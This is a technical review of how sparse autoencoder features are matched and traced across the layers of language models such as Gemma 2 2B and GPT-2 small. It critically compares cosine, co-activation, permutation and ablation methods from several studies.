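| 19/res/15694 | Measurements and results in particle physics |
| 24/res/14548 | Particle physics and the Standard Model |

The chain changes most at layers 7 and 17. The layer 7 feature has a cosine of 0.82 with its MLP predecessor and only 0.30 with its residual predecessor, the dark matter feature. For the layer 17 feature, the cosines are 0.79 with the MLP and 0.48 with the residual stream. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the graph begins with science and experiments in general, that the MLP at layer 7 adds the theme of measurement, and that the MLP at layer 17 moves the chain towards theory. They classify the layer 7 and layer 17 features as processed.

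Under the paper's own scheme, the layer 7 feature looks more like a newborn one, unless a cosine of 0.30 with the residual predecessor counts as high. A rough calculation supports this. If the two predecessors are perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with the feature add up to the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the plane they span. That share is 76% at layer 7, with 9 percentage points from the residual predecessor, and 85% at layer 17, with 23 points from the residual predecessor. "Processed" therefore fits layer 17 much better than layer 7. The cutoff of 0.5 used elsewhere in the paper would remove both residual links, and the history of 24/res/14548 would then begin at layer 17.

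Features that are closer in direction don't always have more similar descriptions. The MLP feature at layer 7 lies about 35 degrees from the particle physics feature it is supposed to have shaped, yet its description is about datasets and machine learning. The dark matter feature has a much closer description but lies 73 degrees away. At layer 0, the search returns a feature about family relationships, which is an implausible ancestor for particle physics. The supposed shift from measurement to theory is also uneven, because the descriptions at layers 19 and 25 mention measurements again.

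The geometry shows that certain pairs of decoder vectors are close and that the links are weak at layers 7 and 17. But the account of experiments turning into theory comes from short automatic descriptions and depends on a reader's judgment about which of their words matter. The team's method for choosing starting features also favours coherent stories. For each theme it wanted to steer, it looked for suitable features on Neuronpedia, built their flow graphs and kept a feature only if its meaning stayed consistent and relevant along the graph. Otherwise it continued searching. The team chose 24/res/14548 this way, so the consistent theme of its graph doesn't show how often an arbitrary feature has a coherent history.

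### London and weddings

Two other graphs concern steering, which means adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations to push the model's text towards a theme. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy reported in 2024 that strong steering with 12/res/14455, a feature described as mentions of London, produced text about fashion, design and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues built the feature's flow graph and found descriptions about fashion in the early layers and about conferences at layers 17 and 18. They suggest reading the whole graph as being about fashion and design exhibitions in London. The graph for 12/res/4230, a feature for weddings and marriage ceremonies, begins with official meetings and agreements. The researchers relate this to the official side of a wedding and note that steering with the feature makes words about ceremonies more frequent.

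Both explanations came after the steering results. The London graph would be better evidence if someone had used it to predict the fashion theme before steering. Such explanations are also easy to find, because many features have similar descriptions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) counted over 150 features whose descriptions mention coffee across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1, about five per layer, and reported that they steer the model differently. So a chain whose descriptions all mention the same subject may still link features that do different things.

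### Whether the MLP created the feature

A high MLP score means that the MLP's dictionary contains a direction close to $f$, so the MLP can write something like $f$ into the residual stream, but it may not do so on the tokens where the target feature is active. Laptev and colleagues separately checked which predecessors are active together with their targets and tested the effect of removing them. Because each score is a maximum, an MLP feature that points opposite to $f$ and cancels it never appears as a predecessor, so the graph can show blocks adding features but not removing them.

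In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested the inference by intervening on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained dictionaries for the residual stream after layer 7, the MLP output of layer 8 and the residual stream after layer 8. They ran the model on 20 million tokens and collected triples of features. Each triple contained a residual stream feature and an MLP feature that were active together, and a target feature after layer 8 that the MLP changed. For each triple, they removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured the change in the target. They called an effect strong if the target's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

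Of 262,735 triples, 14.5% showed a strong effect. The share was 70.2% among the 3,211 triples in which the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7. A high cosine is therefore good evidence that the MLP feature affects the target, though about three in ten of these triples showed no strong effect.

Low scores were much less informative. In 88.0% of the triples with a strong effect, neither the MLP feature nor the earlier residual stream feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. At a cutoff of 0.4, the share was still 62.1%. In a smaller check on Gemma 3 4B, between layers 21 and 22, Droste and colleagues found 53.6% at the 0.7 cutoff and 18.9% at 0.4. They tested only the 30,000 top-ranked triples there and describe the result as weaker, because the MLP cosine recovered many of the strongest effects.

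These percentages do not directly measure how many links a flow graph misses. Laptev and colleagues always take the nearest direction and accept MLP features at 0.25 or even 0.15, so some triples below 0.7 would still appear in their graphs. Droste and colleagues also selected the triples in which the MLP changed the target most, which leaves out most features that simply pass through the layer. Their criterion for a strong effect is fairly easy to meet, because a sparse feature is zero on most tokens and so has a small standard deviation. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, meets it by losing a fifth of its activation. Even so, the finding is a serious problem for the "unexplained" reading, because a feature with three low scores may have a clear cause in the layer that no single decoder vector resembles.

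Another experiment removed earlier residual stream features and measured the effect on MLP features. In 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, the MLP feature's activation changed strongly. The MLP computes its output from what is already in the stream, so a "newborn" feature is a new direction, but the information behind it may have been there before.

Which MLP feature is named as the creator also depends on which dictionary is used. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained two dictionaries on the MLP output at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 4.81% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. If 7/mlp/6110 is a typical feature, a second dictionary for the same MLP might have no close equivalent. A cosine of 0.82 may also be too low to assume that two features do the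 same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares dictionaries for a vision model, most feature pairs that passed a test for having the same effect on the output had decoder cosines above roughly 0.96.

### Graphs on other models

Laptev and colleagues also computed their scores for Llama Scope but did not build flow graphs from them. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) automated the construction of these graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It links two features if the cosine of their decoder vectors exceeds one cutoff and both activations exceed another on the same input. It then keeps the links that occur more often on prompts showing a target behaviour, such as toxic text, than on contrasting prompts. Only active features need comparing, so with 60 active features at each of two layers, there are 3,600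 pairs per token instead of 268 million.

Requiring joint activation rules out links between features that never occur together, which a comparison of weights alone would allow. However, Saadatinia and colleagues use dictionaries at only four layers of Gemma (6, 12, 18 and 24), so each link spans six layers. In Llama, the gaps range from five to eight layers. Balagansky and colleagues found that matched features kept much of their similarity for only about five layers. Saadatinia and colleagues say that their two criteria only approximate causal influence, and they base their causal claims on the effects of steering rather than on individual links.

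Other 2026 methods replace the cosine. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a matrix of weighted links between the features of consecutive layers from their activations on many prompts. It averages the activations over the tokens of each prompt, which discards the information about where in the text the features were active. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) represents each feature by a distribution of activations instead of one vector, and compares this approach with SAE Match and the nearest-direction method on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. The distributions did better than single vectors in most of its main experiments.

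How long the chains last may depend heavily on the model. In Gemma 2 9B, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found close counterparts in adjacent layers for an important feature at layer 28, but this again is a single selected feature. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compared decoder vectors across the layers of a model trained on single-cell gene activity. Only 2–3% of features at any layer had a match at the next, and 98.2% of layer 0 features lasted three layers or fewer. The paper concludes that the model rebuilds its biological features at every layer, but some of this pattern could also arise if the separately trained dictionaries divide up the same content differently.

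## Which features fire together across layers

Comparing decoder vectors shows whether two features point in similar directions, but not whether they respond to the same text. Testing that requires running the language model on text and recording which features are active on each token. Two features fire together when they are active on the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues matched features this way in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, which appeared in October 2024, the same month as SAE Match. They had briefly tried comparing decoder vectors, but dropped the idea because the early results were not promising.

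### Four measures of firing together

The researchers used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and a public set of residual stream autoencoders with 24,576 features per layer. Each autoencoder reads the stream just before its layer, so the features at layer 0 describe the token embeddings. The researchers ran the model on 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared every feature with every feature at the next layer, for a total of 11 pairs of layers and about 6.6 billion pairs of features.

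Three of their four measures require deciding whether a feature is active on a token. The strongest activation varies widely between features, so one feature might never reach a cutoff that another almost always reaches. Balcells and colleagues therefore count a feature as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum. This rule ignores weak activations and makes the cutoff depend on the feature's largest activation in the sample. In autoencoders trained with BatchTopK, whether a feature fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) removes this dependence by giving each feature a fixed threshold, calibrated on 5 million tokens so that the feature fires about as often as before.

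Once activity is a yes or a no, all the evidence about a pair of features fits in a small table of counts. Here is an invented example with 10,000 tokens, in which the earlier feature responds to the word "evidence" and the later one to evidence in court:

| | Later feature active | Later feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature active | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Earlier feature inactive | 4 | 9,896 | 9,900 |
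| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is:

$$J=\frac{36}{36+64+4}\approx 0.35 .$$

Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one is also active, here $36/100=0.36$. Necessity is the share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one is also active, here $36/40=0.90$. These two measures are asymmetric. The later court feature rarely fires without the earlier general one, which often fires on its own.

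The fourth measure, the Pearson correlation, uses the strength of the activations. For activations $f$ and $g$ it is

$$r=\frac{\overline{fg}-\bar f\,\bar g}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_g},$$

where the bars are averages over all tokens and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. It equals 1 when one activation is a rising linear function of the other. If both features in the example were always active at the same strength, $r$ would be 0.57.

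### Features passed on from the previous layer

Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passing through to the next layer if it has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more with at least one feature there. By this count, more than half of the features appear and disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. They suggest that the earlier layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops from the residual stream.

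One feature that persists across layers is for panic. A chain of matched features runs from 0/21891 to 5/21017, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, described the features in this chain with phrases about panic, fear and urgency. Layer 0 contains only embeddings, so the feature is already present in the embeddings and continues through layer 5.

An experimenter chose the 0.95 cutoff by hand, checking random pairs near a candidate value, judging from GPT-3.5's descriptions whether the two features meant the same thing, and raising or lowering the value accordingly. Those descriptions are often wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 described 3/7661 as names followed by a country or position, but the feature actually responds to the letters "aur". Its partner at layer 4 also responds to "aur", and the two features have a correlation of 0.998. Errors like this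 make good matches look bad, which would push the cutoff up. Co-firing can help find such errors, because a pair with a very high correlation and clashing descriptions probably has at least one wrong description.

A cutoff of 0.95 also rules out many matches between a feature and a narrower or broader version of it. If a rare feature covers only part of another's activations, the two correlate at roughly the square root of the share it covers, as in the earlier case of one feature divided into several. A later feature that misses more than about 10% of the earlier one's tokens therefore falls below 0.95. In the example above, the general "evidence" feature would count as having disappeared and the court feature as having appeared, although the necessity between them is 0.90. An unknown part of the 80% must be features that became narrower or broader.

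A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's dictionary fails to represent it, even though it is still in the stream. Balcells and colleagues checked this for features whose necessity was below 0.4 with every feature at the next layer. On the tokens where such a feature was active, they measured how much of the next dictionary's reconstruction error lay along the feature's old decoder vector. They saw no sign of the missing features there and concluded that these features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged. The test makes it unlikely that the next dictionary overlooked them. But if the next dictionary rebuilds the old direction from several other features, the error contains nothing along that direction, and the result looks the same as if the model had removed it.

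### Logical combinations and specialisation

Necessity and sufficiency behave like approximate logical implications when they are close to 1. If a later feature has a necessity of 0.99 with each of two earlier features, both were active on at least 98% of the tokens where it fired. Balcells and colleagues searched for later features with exactly two such partners, at values of 0.999 or more. Two of the results are:

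| Measure | Earlier features | Later feature |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (like AND) | 1/9238, the Baltic region; 1/12192, place names, especially Estonia | 2/20513, Estonia |
| Sufficiency (like OR) | 0/303, organisations with "Life" in their name; 0/7012, MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | 1/17435, "Life" |

High necessity means that both earlier features are active whenever the Estonia feature is. A true AND gate also requires the Estonia feature to be active whenever both earlier features are, which cannot be confirmed from counts for pairs of features. Similarly, sufficiency means that the later feature is active whenever either "Life" feature is, but it may also be active when neither is. The paper gives examples but no total, so it is unclear how common such combinations are.

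Counting three features at once gets closer to the question. Droste and colleagues did this to choose which triples to test on Pythia-160M. For an earlier residual stream feature $s$, an MLP feature $u$ and a later feature with activation $z$, they compute

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[z\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[z\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathrm{std}(z)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z\mid s,u]$ is the average of $z$ over tokens on which both $s$ and $u$ are active. If $z$ averages 0.1 overall, 0.5 when $s$ is active, 0.7 when $u$ is active and 4.0 when both are, the numerator is 2.9. It would be zero if the two features simply added their separate effects. A pairwise comparison, whether of weights or of activations, has no equivalent of this score.

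Balcells and colleagues also found features that become more specialised in later layers. Feature 2/24349 responds to "evidence" in court cases, discussions of the causes of economic events and scientific data. Two layers later, 4/8314 responds mainly to "evidence" in court, and other features respond to it in other contexts. Feature 5/16673 responds to "special" in several contexts, while 7/5871 focuses on the word in the title of a law enforcement official. The team found the "evidence" relation by counting which feature at the previous layer was most often active when a given feature fired, according to *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a post summarising the work.

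Earlier sections called this pattern a split, and it too could come from the dictionaries rather than the model. The researchers have no theory of how specialisation happens, but they suggest comparing the decoder vectors of the general and the specific feature to find how they differ.

### Communities of features

Links between single pairs do not show which features belong together across the whole model. Balcells and colleagues looked for communities, which are groups of features with many strong links among themselves and few to the rest. They set similarities below 0.1 to zero and applied two standard algorithms, Louvain and Leiden. Both can search for the grouping with the highest modularity,

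$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\mathbb{1}[c_i=c_j],$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between features $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of the links at $i$, $m$ is the total weight in the graph, and $c_i$ is the community of $i$. The fraction is the weight one would expect between $i$ and $j$ if the links were placed at random. Louvain starts with every feature on its own, moves features one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises $Q$ most, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. Leiden adds a step that keeps each community well connected.

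Many of the resulting communities are long chains with one feature per layer, all responding to mostly the same tokens. Others, such as one covering the programming language C++, contain several features at each layer. In the "evidence" and "special" communities, features at the same layer had decoder vectors with cosines of at least 0.75. The algorithm had not used the decoder vectors, so this similarity is some independent support for these groups. However, one community combines two concepts, the names "Allen" and "Adams".

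The groups depend on the analyst's choices, including the similarity measure, the cutoff and whether the links are weighted. Modularity also suits this kind of graph poorly because its random baseline allows links between any two features, whereas here only features in neighbouring layers can be linked. Balcells and colleagues suggest that an algorithm made for layered graphs might find more meaningful groups.

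*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds similar groups from a single prompt in Gemma 2 2B. It keeps the features that rank among the five strongest on at least one token of the prompt, and removes those that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. It then links features in neighbouring layers whose activations across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9. The linked features form separate groups. In prompts about countries, some groups correspond to a country and others to a relation such as "capital city". Eight of ten country groups start at the first layer, while most relation groups occupy only the last quarter to half of the model.

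A correlation over a few dozen tokens is weak evidence by itself. Two features that are active only on the same single token of the prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. The pieces are more convincing because they recur across prompts. For example, prompts about China's capital and its currency gave identical China pieces. Deng and colleagues also found that removing or amplifying the pieces changed the model's answers in predictable ways.

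### Whether the matched predecessors are active

Laptev and colleagues instead matched features by comparing weights, then used activations to check the matches. On any token where a residual stream feature is active, each of its three matched predecessors (in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output) is either active or not, so there are eight possible combinations. For example, the feature falls into the group "From MLP" if only the MLP predecessor is active, and into "From nowhere" if none is.

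The researchers took 250 samples from each of four datasets (general web text, short children's stories, mathematical text and Python code) and picked five random tokens from each sample, for 5,000 tokens in total. They assigned every active feature at every layer to a group. They then compared the groups' cosine scores from the weights using a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank higher than those in another. They ran the test for every pair of groups at each layer and in each dataset, and calculated the share of tests with $p<0.001$.

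The groups "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" differ only in whether the attention predecessor is active. The attention score differed significantly between them in 100% of the tests, as expected if a high cosine goes with joint activation. But the residual score also differed in 67% of the tests and the MLP score in 72%, although the activity of those predecessors is the same in both groups. Across all pairs of groups in which the MLP predecessor was active in both, the residual score differed in 87% of the tests. So the scores are related to activity, but less simply than the four interpretations of high and low scores suggest.

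The shares also don't measure how large the differences are. With tens of thousands of active features per layer, even a small shift is statistically significant. A feature's scores come from its weights, so they are the same on every token. If a common feature enters the tests once for each token on which it fires, the tests treat copies of one observation as independent, which makes the $p$-values too small.

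### Three depth ranges, and two results against the simple story

Laptev and colleagues divide the layers of Gemma 2 2B into three ranges by how common each group of features is. In layers 0–5, "From nowhere" and "From RES" (only the predecessor in the previous residual stream is active) are the most common, but the proportions are unstable. The proportions are fairly stable in layers 6–15. In layers 16–25, "From RES" becomes more common, while "From MLP" reaches a local peak around layer 18 and then declines. The researchers interpret this as a sign that fewer new features form late in the model.

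The pattern is similar in Llama Scope, with breaks after layers 8 and 16 of 32 and the same late rise of "From RES". The groups there are more even in size, and those with an active attention predecessor are much more common. Laptev and colleagues suspect that this difference arises because the attention dictionaries they trained for Gemma may not have been good enough. They also relate the three ranges to earlier work on individual neurons, which divided models into the first 20%, the next 40% and the last 40% of layers. Gemma's ranges are close to this division, at 23%, 38% and 38%, while Llama's fit less well, at 28%, 25% and 47%.

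This seems to contradict the finding that 80% of GPT-2's later features appear or disappear at each layer, but the two studies count different things. Balcells and colleagues count each dictionary feature once and require an almost identical pattern of activation over 10 million tokens. Laptev and colleagues count a feature every time it fires and check only whether its predecessor is active on that token. Their figures therefore give more weight to frequent features, and they count a general feature that becomes a narrow one as inherited. The studies also use different models, so the results don't show whether later layers mostly preserve features or mostly replace them.

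"From nowhere" is the largest group on Gemma, although a flow graph suggests that every feature has a source. The researchers attribute this to sporadic activations or matching errors. Part of it comes from allowing only one match. When they checked the five nearest features, they found many more active predecessors, though five candidates are also more likely than one to include a feature that is active by coincidence. Other features in the group may have causes that no single decoder vector resembles, such as information that attention brought from other tokens.

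A feature's group can also change from token to token. A feature that falls into "From ATT" on one token has a probability of 0.45 of falling into "From RES & ATT" on another, and features move in and out of "From nowhere" especially often. A feature's three cosine scores never change, so a flow graph gives it a single history, but on actual text the same feature may come from the previous layer in one sentence and from the MLP in the next. A label such as "newborn" therefore describes at best what usually happens, and Laptev and colleagues conclude that one needs to estimate the most probable groups for each feature.

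### What joint activation can and cannot show

Features that fire together can be matched across layers even if their directions have changed. In the earlier example, where directions turn by 40 degrees at each layer, comparing weights directly pairs a concept with the wrong feature after two layers, but the correct feature would still fire almost exactly when the original does.

Feature directions or scales seem to shift considerably between layers in GPT-2 small. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) took an autoencoder trained at layer 8 and applied it unchanged to other layers. The unexplained share of the variance was 14% at layer 8, 30% at layer 7, 25% at layer 9, 77% at layer 4 and 138% at layer 10. A share above 100% means that the reconstruction is less accurate than using the average activation vector for every token. One feature fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer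 8 and on 84–99% at layer 10. Comparing weights would have scored this as a perfect match, because the weights were the same at both layers. A shift in the average activation could explain some of these changes even if no direction turned.

Such changes can also reverse in later layers. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained small autoencoders at single layers of the 36-layer Pythia-12B and ran them on the other layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 faded through the middle of the model and partly returned near the end. Links between neighbouring layers would show this as one feature vanishing and an unrelated one appearing many layers later. The evidence covers only the last token of exam questions and dictionaries of 512 features. Only the strongest feature can fire on each question, so some feature fires even where the dictionary fits the layer badly.

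A decoder vector may also point in the correct direction even though its feature almost never activates. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that this happens in a TopK autoencoder when other features nearly always have larger inputs. Counting activations would reveal such a case, but comparing decoder vectors cannot.

Two features firing together does not show that one causes the other. Both might respond to the same word through separate mechanisms, and a feature for a politician's name will often fire together with one for politicians, although the two mean different things. Balcells and colleagues think it more plausible that the earlier feature usually contributes to the later one. When they removed earlier features, the effect on later ones was larger on average for more similar pairs. This held for all four similarity measures, though the relationship was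 weakest for Jaccard. Even so, they describe their graph as primarily correlational. Shared activation in a crosscoder would not prove causation either.

### The cost in text

Methods that use activations differ widely in how much text they need:

| Work | Text | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| SAE Match and nearest-direction matching | None | The weights of every pair of features |
| Balcells and colleagues | 10 million tokens | Every pair of features at neighbouring layers |
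| Droste and colleagues | 20 million tokens | Triples drawn from the 64 strongest features per token |
| Laptev and colleagues, activation check | 5,000 tokens | Each active feature and its three existing matches |
| Deng and colleagues | One short prompt at a time | The strongest features in that prompt |

Laptev and colleagues need few tokens because they have already used the weights to choose candidate matches. Searching without candidates takes far more tokens. Over 10 million tokens, GPT-2's dictionaries produce about 3 trillion activation values, too many to store. Balcells and colleagues therefore kept only running totals for each pair of features, updated with every batch, and this still produced about 100 GB of similarity values.

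Rare features determine how much text is needed. Two unrelated features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens will fire together about ten times in 10 million tokens by chance, and the researchers treat ten or fewer joint activations as too few to trust. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs had too few with 2 million tokens, and 86% with 10 million. Most of those pairs are probably unrelated, but a feature that fires once in a million tokens would also have too few joint activations with a perfect match. Using 100 million tokens instead changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average. However, nearly all of the billions of correlations are close to zero, so this average is weak evidence that the matches of rare features are stable.

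## Skipping layers, removing features and steering with matched features

The comparisons described so far leave the language model unchanged. But if a feature at layer 14 continues as a particular feature at layer 15, the first feature's activation should roughly predict the second's, and removing the first should weaken the second. Researchers have tested matches in both ways. They have also amplified or suppressed matched features at several layers at once to steer the text a model writes.

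### Replacing a layer with a permutation

Balagansky and colleagues used their matches to predict the residual stream one layer ahead. With $P$ as the permutation that SAE Match finds between layers $t$ and $t+1$, they compute

$$f^{(t)}=\sigma\!\left(W^{(t)}_{\mathrm{enc}}x^{(t)}+b^{(t)}_{\mathrm{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat f^{(t+1)}=P f^{(t)},\qquad \hat x^{(t+1)}=W^{(t+1)}_{\mathrm{dec}}\hat f^{(t+1)}+b^{(t+1)}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

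The encoder at layer $t$ turns the residual stream into feature activations, the permutation assigns each activation to the matched feature at layer $t+1$, and that layer's decoder builds a vector from them. The model continues from this vector, skipping the attention and MLP blocks in between.

Folding matters here because activations at the two layers are on different scales. Suppose a feature has activation $z$ and threshold $\theta^A$, and its partner has decoder vector $b$ and threshold $\theta^B$. The folded activation is $z/\theta^A$ and the folded decoder vector is $\theta^B b$, so the prediction contains

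$$z\,\frac{\theta^B}{\theta^A}\,b.$$

With thresholds of 2 and 3, an activation of 4 adds $6b$ with folding and $4b$ without it. The residual stream grows with depth in Gemma 2 2B, so this correction is usually in the right direction.

The researchers measured how much the model's loss rises when it continues from the predicted vector, and how close that vector is to the real one. They call the second measure explained variance and define it as

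$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\hat x^{(t+1)}-x^{(t+1)}\right)}{\mathrm{Var}\!\left(x^{(t+1)}\right)}.$$

This ratio is the share of variance left unexplained, so it is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for one that always gives the same vector. The researchers treat higher values as better, so their plots presumably show 1 minus this ratio.

Balagansky and colleagues ran the test on 100 samples each of web text, code and Wikipedia articles. From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer in this way raised the loss only slightly. The rise was smallest on web text, but it was noticeable at the last layer on code. Before layer 10 the predictions were worse. They conclude that matched features have similar meanings and can approximate the next layer's activations from layer 10 on.

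However, one layer changes the residual stream only slightly, so even a crude prediction can do well. A natural baseline skips the layer and passes on the reconstruction from layer $t$ without any matching. Folded matching did worse than this baseline in the early layers and only caught up with it later. Both predictions use the same features and activations but different decoder vectors and biases. If the matches showed how each feature's direction changes between layers, the decoder vectors from layer $t+1$ should have predicted that layer better than those from layer $t$. They did not, so skipping later layers may do little harm mostly because those layers change the stream so little. Neither prediction can include a feature that first appears at layer $t+1$ or information that attention brings in from other tokens.

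Balagansky and colleagues also tried switching to the new decoder vectors only for matches below a chosen distance and keeping the old vectors for all other features. Closer matches gave higher explained variance, which supports using distance as a sign of match quality. But the strictest cutoff switches nothing and so nearly reproduces the baseline, so the trend could also mean that it is best to keep the old vectors.

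The researchers also compared five dictionaries with different L0 values for layers 20 and 21. A higher L0 reduced the loss for every method, but the explained variance of the matched prediction peaked at an L0 of about 70. The researchers suggest that sparser dictionaries reconstruct the stream poorly, while more than 100 active features are hard to match all correctly.

The dictionaries used for most experiments have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 at layers 0 to 4. Choosing dictionaries with more similar L0 values improved the predictions. But from layer 5 to layer 9, L0 stays between 68 and 73, so uneven sparsity can't explain why the language model judge gave almost no "SAME" verdicts in those layers.

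### Comparing maps between two dictionaries

Laptev and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare matching rules on the dictionaries for the residual stream after layers 14 and 15. They replaced the permutation with a general matrix $T$ that maps activations from one dictionary to the other. The encoder at layer 14, the matrix and the decoder at layer 15 together act like a transcoder for a whole layer.

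The matrix that linked features by the single nearest decoder direction explained the most variance, more than the permutation or a version that kept the two nearest. Folding helped when used to rescale activations, but it had almost no effect on which features the permutation paired, as one would expect from the algebra of the assignment problem.

The permutation probably does worse because it allows only one-to-one matches. Using two matches may lower the score by counting the activation twice, even if the second link is real. The entries of $T$ are zeros and ones, so a feature with two partners passes its full activation to both. In the earlier two-feature example, $a_1$ has cosines of 0.96 and 0.80 with the two later features. Using only the first reproduces 96% of $a_1$'s contribution along its own direction, while using both gives 176%.

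Fitted weights could split the activation between the two partners. Every map in the comparison comes directly from the weights of the two dictionaries, although a diagram in the paper calls $T$ a "learned transition matrix".

The nearest thing to a trained map works on the residual stream itself. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fit a linear map by regression that predicts the stream at layer $l+k$ from the stream at layer $l$ on the same token:

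$$\hat v_{l+k}=T v_l+b.$$

They then take the decoder vector $d$ of a feature at the later layer and compare $d\cdot v_{l+k}$ with $d\cdot\hat v_{l+k}$ over many tokens. The $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the real values that the prediction accounts for. If it is high, the earlier stream already contained the feature's content in a form a linear map can read. If it is low, the layers in between probably computed that content, or attention brought it from another token.

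For features at layer 10, maps spanning one or four layers predicted many features with an $R^2$ above 0.95. Predictions generally got worse over longer distances and were worse for features in later layers. The exception was layer 21, where the average $R^2$ was lowest when the map started ten layers earlier and improved as the starting point moved further back. The researchers can't yet explain this.

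The paper also estimated how many dimensions of the stream a linear map can carry forward. The estimate was about 2,198 dimensions between neighbouring layers, 1,453 over seven layers and 1,291 over ten.

The paper tested the predicted vectors by substituting them into the model at 5 of 256 positions. When the map spanned fewer than five layers, this did less than 1.2% of the harm caused by setting those vectors to zero, and when it spanned ten, 7.1%. These percentages look small partly because setting activations to zero is so damaging. A high $R^2$ between neighbouring layers is also not very surprising, since most of the stream passes through a layer unchanged.

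This method doesn't require one earlier feature to account for a later one, so it avoids some problems of matching but cannot identify which earlier feature a later one corresponds to. Szablewski and Masiak point out that their map cannot distinguish a feature carried forward from one that is a linear combination of earlier features, so they probably undercount new features. They tested only one model. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead trains sparse features from the start to predict the next layer's activations.

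### Removing a feature's predecessors

A more direct test of a match is to remove the earlier feature and see whether the later one still fires. Laptev and colleagues did this by changing the strength of chosen features in the activation vector $h$:

$$h\leftarrow h+(r-1)\sum_j a_j d_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder vector. With $r=1$ nothing changes, and with $r=0$ the feature's whole contribution disappears. They made the change on a single token, at the layer's input or at the output of its attention or MLP block, depending on where the predecessor was. Then they checked the target feature at the end of the layer.

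They took 35 web texts, chose five random tokens from each and sampled up to 25 active features per token at layers 6, 12 and 18. This gave 13,106 target features. For each one they chose predecessors in four ways:

| Method | Feature removed at each position |
|---|---|
| Permutation | The partner under one-to-one matching |
| Top 1 | The feature with the nearest decoder vector |
| Top 5 | The five features with the nearest decoder vectors |
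| Random | One of those five, chosen at random |

They counted how often a target with at least one active predecessor became inactive, and measured how much its activation fell. Removing a feature chosen at random from the five nearest deactivated far fewer targets than removing the nearest one, so the cosine ranking helps identify which features affect the target. Removing all five worked about as well as removing the nearest one when the active predecessors were in the MLP or attention output. The methods differed mainly when a residual stream predecessor was active together with an MLP or attention predecessor.

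Removing one active predecessor reduced a target's activation less when the target had several than when it had only one. In most cases, Laptev and colleagues had to remove every active predecessor they had identified to deactivate the target. Even then, in many cases the target was as likely to stay active as to become inactive. They take this as a sign that their method misses some causes.

This fits the intervention results of Droste and colleagues, who found that most strong MLP feature effects came from features whose decoder vectors did not resemble the target's. Information from other tokens is another likely cause, because the researchers removed features only at the token where they found the target. They also found that a target's activation fell nonlinearly as they reduced $r$, which they attribute to other routes through the model still carrying the information.

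Removing a residual stream predecessor sometimes also deactivated the matching MLP or attention feature, so the two predecessors of one target are not always independent. The MLP may be reading the residual stream feature and writing a related direction back into the stream. A flow graph would then show two separate links for what is partly one path.

Some of the measured effect follows from how the researchers chose the predecessors. Removing a residual stream predecessor with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$ lowers the input to a target feature with encoder row $e$ by $a\,(e\cdot d)$, even if the attention and MLP blocks do nothing different. If $e$ points roughly the same way as the target's decoder vector, $e\cdot d$ is large exactly when the match is close. With $a = 10$ and $e\cdot d = 0.8$, the input falls by 8, which may be enough to push it below the target's threshold.

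This effect is causal, but it mostly shows that the direction persists through the layer. It doesn't show that the model used the earlier feature to compute the later one. Comparing against a randomly chosen candidate doesn't control for this, since lower-ranked candidates overlap less with the target. A stricter control would subtract a vector that has the same overlap but doesn't correspond to any matched feature. If the target's activation fell just as much, it wouldn't matter which predecessor was removed.

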